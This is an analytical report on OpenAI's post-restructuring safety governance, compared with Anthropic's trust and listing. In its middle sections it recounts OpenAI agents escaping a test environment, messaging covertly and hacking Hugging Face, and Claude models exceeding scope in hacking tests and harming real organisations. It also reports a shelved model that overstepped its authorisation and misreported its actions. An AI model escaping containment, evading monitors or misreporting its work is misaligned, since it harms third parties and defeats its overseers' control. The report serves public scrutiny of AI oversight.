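The attorneys general and OpenAI defend the new structure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said it "requires primacy for safety and security". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", as Ebrahim (2026) reports. OpenAI emphasises that the Foundation still controls the company.

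Some outside experts also saw gains. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but he wanted to see who its members would be and how active they were. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the result was better than expected. The nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene.

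Critics object that the mission now takes priority only in safety and security decisions. On other subjects, such as lobbying, the company's directors can balance it against shareholders' interests. Critics also object to the loss of the profit limits and of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Removing the profit limits may affect safety as well as charity, because an investor who had reached a limit had nothing more to gain from a risky launch. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

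Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the settlement with different baselines. Delaware's announcement begins with OpenAI's original proposal to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and the settlement is better than that proposal on every test in the table. But OpenAI wrote the proposal itself and never carried it out. The settlement kept only part of the nonprofit oversight that already existed, so it did not strengthen that check.

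Other critics compare the settlement with what they think the law required. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in April 2025 that the nonprofit would breach its duty to the public by giving up control, because that control was so central to its purpose. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to a fully independent charity. It cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit business in the 1990s. A transfer would have ended the overlap between the boards, but a charity without control rights could not have halted a model.

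Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. If so, the general control the nonprofit gave up was already worth little, and the new agreements with public officials might be worth more than they appear.

The autumn of 2024 is the best baseline for judging the restructuring alone. By then the nonprofit had both general control and a committee that could delay releases. The settlement took away some of that authority and mainly made the rest clearer and harder to repeal. Compared with just before the crisis, the nonprofit has less authority overall but better rights to information and staff, which public officials can enforce.

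The narrower authority may also be easier to use. Dismissing Altman threatened the jobs and shares of almost everyone at OpenAI. Employees and investors lose much less when one model is delayed for a few weeks, so they have less reason to fight the delay.

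## How OpenAI's safety checks worked in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt a release and a legal right of access to the company's staff and information. In May, its chair, Zico Kolter, gave the first public account of how it had used that power when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had attacked another company, an incident that tested parts of the oversight structure that a routine release would not.

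### Two formal delays

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, models were delayed while the committee waited for information or more data it had requested before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging and rated OpenAI as complying with this part of its agreements.

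The testimony is the best evidence that the committee influences OpenAI's decisions. If OpenAI had created it only for show, it would probably have changed few decisions from the start. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because managers who have had to wait for the committee once have a reason to bring better evidence next time.

But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as delays. How many releases the committee reviewed is also unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how often it objects. The committee has had the power to delay releases since September 2024, so both formal requests may have come before the October 2025 agreements.

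The lack of pushback is ambiguous too, since managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee at a trial where OpenAI was accused of abandoning its mission.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, were part of a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities, and nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

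Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI knew, mostly from the company's own reports and from press interviews:

1. In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed this but did not understand its significance.
2. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
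3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. Repairing the damage also wiped the message board, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate.
4. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.
5. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

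The damage seems to have been limited, although the agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The early warnings were less clear at the time than they are now, because a company running a huge number of tests will see many odd results. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI had seen the agents communicate, linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and lost a server. OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors that check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

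One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". NASA had similarly grown used to foam falling off the shuttle because earlier flights had landed safely.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

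OpenAI's reply is partly right, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was worse. Its agents broke through the isolation themselves, whereas the other two incidents began with a misconfigured test environment. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents also worked together. Some of the misbehaviour happened during training, which could have reinforced it in a model still under development.

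### What the committee could have stopped

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the message board in May, the warning in June or the server crash in July. If nobody had, the check failed because the committee lacked information. If the committee knew and let the evaluations resume, it misjudged the risk.

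Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped if they had heard nothing either.

The committee's authority was also least clear here, because the 7 July decision was about internal testing, not a release. This gap in the agreements' wording mattered within nine months of the restructuring.

The rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues is similarly limited. It does little good if a decision never reaches the directors, and responders made the decision of 27 June.

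### Part-time overseers and dissolved teams

The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to support their oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the restructuring, mostly to give away money. It planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. As of September, it had no chief executive.

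Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to rule out an oversight role for the nonprofit. The agreements allow the committee to borrow staff from the company, but there is little sign that it has.

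The company has also lost some of its own safety staff. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by the coalition EyesOnOpenAI, lists four dissolved safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Its dates are inconsistent, with one passage placing all four dissolutions after the restructuring and another spreading them over roughly two years. OpenAI disbanded the first two teams in 2024. A company can dissolve a team and move its work elsewhere, so the count is weak evidence that OpenAI does less safety work. The departure of its head of safety systems, announced days before the company disclosed the attack, is a more specific loss.

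Two more directors joined in July: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. They sit on both boards, and their companies are OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. EyesOnOpenAI says Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties make the board less independent than the small number of OpenAI employees on it suggests, though they do not show that any director put money before safety.

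### Two sets of safety rules

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Not For Private Gain considers the newer document a watered-down version of the older one.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
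|---|---|---|
| Models with "critical" dangerous abilities | OpenAI stops developing them further | No such promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on tests and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Penalty under SB 53 for breaking it | None directly | Up to $1 million per violation |

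The stronger promises are therefore in the document that is harder to enforce. The law may have caused this unintentionally, since a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. The older promises could still have some legal force, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. If he wins, companies may find it risky to publish safety policies they do not follow.

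The older framework was also out of date when OpenAI needed it. OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year. In September 2026, the published version still described the company as it was before its restructuring and omitted the committee's power to require safeguards. It also specified no safeguards for models with critical abilities, because OpenAI had planned to write them later, before any model reached that level.

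In August, OpenAI found evidence that its new Astra models might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied its new safeguards to both this finding and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, but restarted its largest training run on 28 August without updating the framework. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a similar problem, since a limit did little good when nobody had set the consequences of crossing it.

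Both the pause and the new safeguards still burdened OpenAI. The additional monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company interested only in appearances would probably have chosen less expensive safeguards.

### Safety cases and incident reports

In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A safety case, which the nuclear and aviation industries use, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate.

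Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof that failed at NASA, where worried engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. If OpenAI had needed a safety case to resume on 7 July, someone would first have had to explain the message board and the crash. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and the guidelines were a first draft. It is also unclear whether the committee would have to approve a safety case or could reject one.

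OpenAI also began to disclose more. In August it published a technical report on the attack, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. In September it reported further incidents and set up a process for disclosing new ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes incident response and disclosure among its standard safeguards.

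Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it told investigators about more than 80. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and some incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. If the comparison is fair, though, the public could not have used OpenAI's reports to judge whether incidents were becoming more common.

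### A safety researcher joins the committee

On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He is an AI safety researcher who helped to develop the method of training models on human feedback, and he once led alignment research at OpenAI. (Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.)

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

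His appointment fills a gap that the 2024 board changes left, because he understands the technology and does not sit on the for-profit's board. He had also publicly called the danger acute, which would make him an awkward choice for a company that wanted only reassurance.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition is more sceptical and suspects that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director by late October, and OpenAI appointed him about six weeks early, during an uproar over its safety practices. OpenAI may well have wanted good publicity, but that does not make Christiano less qualified. It matters more that he has only one vote on a part-time committee and will still need staff and information.

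### Assessors inside the company

Outside organisations had tested OpenAI's models before, but OpenAI set the conditions. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text first. These tests also tended to come late in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier.

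Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
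| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. If a finding depends on conversations with employees, Apollo must get OpenAI to confirm it formally or establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

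Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Each team gets access to certain materials for a set task, whereas an employee could investigate a suspicion across systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, which is too short to count as ongoing access.

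The pilot still moves OpenAI closer to the nuclear industry's peer inspections. METR's task seems the most valuable because METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The main weakness is that OpenAI can decline to renew the agreements. The pilot would be stronger if the safety committee chose the assessors, as audit committees choose auditors, and received their reports directly.

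### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether a model does only what it is authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reports what it did (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

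It is unclear who decided to shelve the model. Jain explained the decision publicly, and under OpenAI's usual procedure the chief executive or someone he designates decides on releases, so management could have acted without the committee. The committee might also have asked for the delay, or managers might have acted because they expected it to. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision only as OpenAI's own and "seemingly unilateral".

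The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons, but weak evidence about the committee. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. California had opened its investigation that month, and Altman had told the UN Security Council five days before the decision that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed it by a few weeks.

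Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same managers could have set a lower safety standard, and outsiders would probably not have noticed.

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Days after OpenAI shelved the model, news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

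All three had worked on the reforms that followed the attack, or on closely related projects. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable so monitors could catch misbehaviour.

They gave their side in a letter to the safety committee and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted within the company's norms as these stood at the time:

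- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside investigators, which the company was still developing during the investigation.
- Balesni had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed his work with board members and senior executives.
- Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes.

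They also denied being the source of a press report about a technique that might make Astra harder to monitor. They said they feared the dismissals would frighten former colleagues into silence and give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside assessors.

OpenAI rejected this account. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had breached trust, but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

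Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence, and both sides have reasons to be selective about what they disclose. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who sees its unreleased research, and it may be unable to discuss employees' conduct in detail. The researchers want to protect their reputations. They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end outside assessment, but its agreements with METR and Apollo six weeks later suggest that it did not.

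The dismissals could weaken safety oversight even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A part-time committee learns about problems from staff, and staff who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. Publishing clear rules for working with outside evaluators, as the researchers requested, would reduce that risk whether or not the dismissals were justified. An investigation of the dismissals by the committee would also help, but it is unclear whether one took place.

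Employees may also have some leverage in favour of safety. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, where "pacing" means keeping AI development from outrunning work on safety. In 2023, employees got a board decision reversed by threatening to leave. A similar threat could support the committee if managers ever refused to delay a model.

### The share listing

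OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August, its finance chief told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, so the listing may come later than the June filing suggested.

There is little reason to count a delayed IPO as a safety reform. Days after OpenAI filed to go public, it emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A company under investigation by that many states has ordinary financial reasons to wait.

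More time before OpenAI lists its shares would still be useful. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm before then that the Foundation will keep its power to appoint directors and that the committee's contractual rights will survive. A listing would put more pressure on managers to meet investors' expectations. But it would also subject OpenAI to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections and to disclosure rules that could force it to publish serious risks.

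### Which outside requirements are binding

Most of the reforms so far are OpenAI's own, so it can reverse them. Governments have added several requirements and inquiries, but only some can force OpenAI to act.

| Requirement or action | Is it binding? | What it asks of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring agreements | Yes | Keep the committee's powers, give it reasonable resources and report on the mission every year |
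| SB 53 in California | Yes | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| State and federal investigations | Official demands for documents are enforceable, but they create no new safety rules | Hand over information |
| California's lawsuit | Only if a court orders changes or the two sides settle | Stop the alleged practices, pay penalties and give up related profits |
| White House Accord | No | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
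| Illinois audit law | Yes, but audits start in 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year |

Bonta's lawsuit could have the largest near-term effect. He sued under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than to enforce the restructuring agreement. He can seek penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might instead count one violation per person misled, which would make the total much larger. An order requiring better containment or monitoring would probably matter more than the penalties.

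The Foundation and the company are both defendants. In 2025 Bonta agreed to let the Foundation oversee OpenAI's safety decisions, and a year later he accused both of endangering the public. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The agreement provided for regular meetings with his office, but these evidently did not give him the information he wanted. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with him.

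In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to EyesOnOpenAI. An investigation can change a company's behaviour before it produces findings, but the effect may fade after the investigation ends.

The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards those auditors will apply. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling commitments under the Accord.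 But studying particular research questions for a few weeks or months is a different job from auditing a whole company against a common standard.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first such state law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits are due in 2028, so the requirement cannot help with any model that OpenAI releases before then. The delay gives auditors time to develop methods, but it also gives opponents time to weaken the law after public concern has faded, as Coffee's theory predicts.

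### The missing mission report

The restructuring agreements also require the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain found none in early September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. If the year runs from the closing of the restructuring on 28 October 2025, the report is late. OpenAI could argue that the first report should cover a full year and so come out after it ends.

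A report could answer many of the questions that the trial and the incident left open. Not For Private Gain calls for one that explains when and why the committee delayed models, what it knew before the attack, and how much money and staff it has. The report would also cover what OpenAI counts as a safety decision and whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

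The agreements do not require that much detail. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies all claim to "benefit humanity". OpenAI could fill a report on that goal with medical research grants and popular products without mentioning the committee.

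## Comparison with Anthropic, xAI and Stability AI

OpenAI had a leadership crisis and also needed huge sums of money, so its history alone cannot show which of the two changed its safety checks. Three other AI companies faced different combinations of these pressures. Anthropic also raised enormous sums, but has had no public fight over who runs it. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran short of money, and its founder left under pressure from investors. At xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, the founder has stayed in control.

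### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. The lawyers who designed the trust described it in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The design therefore cannot have been a response to that crisis. It works as follows:

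1. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profit.
2. After a funding round in 2023, Anthropic created Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which carries no claim on profits.
3. The stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number grew as time passed and the company raised more money.
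4. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at first chose one of the company's five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July 2024 and three that November, according to a news report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

The trustees have sometimes been slow to use this power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on the company's charter, criticized them for leaving an earlier vacancy open. They later appointed several directors, including Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic announced. Jay Kreps, another of their appointees, resigned in May 2026, and five months later they had not replaced him. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that this left three directors chosen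 by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The trust had therefore lost its majority, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) noted that trustees hold no equity. But they can have other reasons to stay on good terms with managers. In August, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

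By late October the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Bernanke and Stubbs had joined Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The four have a lot of experience with large institutions, but none is an AI safety researcher. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

### How shareholders could change the trust

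Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders do not know all the ways to change or dissolve the trust. The charter is public, and before the share listing it allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several shareholder groups agreed.

According to the Longterm Wiki (2026), which checks claims about AI organisations against documents, the charter's provisions on the trust could be amended in two ways from November 2025. One required the agreement of holders of 85% of the voting power, so any group with more than 15% could block it. The other included the consent of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The Longterm Wiki reports that the first threshold had previously been 75%, so the trust became harder to amend after it gained the right to choose most of the board, the reverse of what happens to many crisis reforms.

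The agreement also lets the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders enforce it against the trustees. The charter commentary cites an independent source who said that this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. The commentary does not verify this claim, which is hard to check while the agreement is secret.

### The share listing

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock but offered only one to the public. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the five classes.

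| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
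| N | Mainly business partners | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

(OpenAI's Class N stock does the opposite job, since it lets the OpenAI Foundation appoint directors.)

The founders' 50.1% does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Public investors could be entitled to nearly all of Anthropic's profits and still be unable to replace any director without the founders or the trust. This makes it much harder for investors to remove a safety check, but it also eliminates one way to discipline the founders.

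The trust may also be less secure than its board seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. At OpenAI, the chief executive and staff reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic would have a legal way to overrule the trust. The trust could probably still prevail in a dispute with the founders if employees took its side.

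Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have left and their special stock no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

For now, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules on independence. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a heavily regulated industry tests dangerous products, but neither is an AI specialist.

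### Investors and suppliers

Anthropic's investors have less formal control than its founders, but the company still depends on them. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A safety delay that reduced sales could therefore cost Anthropic funding. Amazon, another large investor, has accepted a 12% cap on its stake.

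Anthropic also has large computing commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz put all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Broadcom's notes help pay for chips, and their interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

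Anthropic had plenty of money when it listed, however. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its operations had brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. In the bargaining model, this gives Anthropic a good fallback if an investor demands a weaker safety check. Pressure to weaken checks is more likely to come from the need to keep sales growing.

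### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

The trust can choose most of the directors, but it is unclear whether it can stop a model's release. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus, and Frazier had not seen an explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust can block important decisions but that Anthropic has not disclosed the terms.

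Before the listing, the company had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To prevent an ordinary release, the trustees would probably have to learn of the danger, persuade their directors to act, and replace any who refused. That could work for a decision that takes months, but it would be much too slow if managers planned to release a model the following week.

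OpenAI's committee has clearer authority to halt a release. On safety issues, OpenAI's directors must also ignore shareholders' interests, while Anthropic's directors must weigh them. But Anthropic's trustees are more independent in one respect, since they have no shares and do not sit on the company's board, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

Most of the trust's known actions are appointments. There appears to be no public case of it removing a director or stopping a model. Trustees also advise management privately, so they may have changed some decisions without outsiders knowing.

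### Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company expects to have as its models become more dangerous. The first version, from September 2023, included a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

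That argument is plausible, but a rule that binds a company only when its rivals accept it does little during a race, when the company most needs it. Anthropic replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports, which gave outsiders more information but made the policy a weaker limit on the company.

Anthropic kept changing its policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several revisions since the February report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new chemical and biological weapons, as well as changes to what Anthropic redacts and how it governs and reviews the reports. A new threshold can correct an old mistake, but it can also hide a problem, as one did at Silicon Valley Bank, so an outsider needs to check the reasons for the change.

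Anthropic loosened its clearest limit without a leadership crisis, which is some of the best evidence in the comparison that competition alone can weaken a safety check. Loosening it may also have been more honest than leaving in place a promise that managers no longer intended to keep.

### Incidents during tests

In 2026, Anthropic had safety failures much like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

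The way Anthropic found these incidents is informative about its oversight:

1. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.
2. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, which found no other case as severe.

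The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and might have stayed hidden longer if Anthropic had not been preparing to show its records to an outsider. The later search was very large, but it relied on one of the company's own models to judge the transcripts, so it could have missed some kinds of misbehaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found another incident in its hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The institute no longer routinely allows internet access in these tests. Of the five incidents, an outsider detected this one, and preparations for an outside review uncovered another.

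Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Given the timing, OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic's search. If so, a crisis at one company can improve oversight at another, and Anthropic is a less useful example of what happens without a crisis.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

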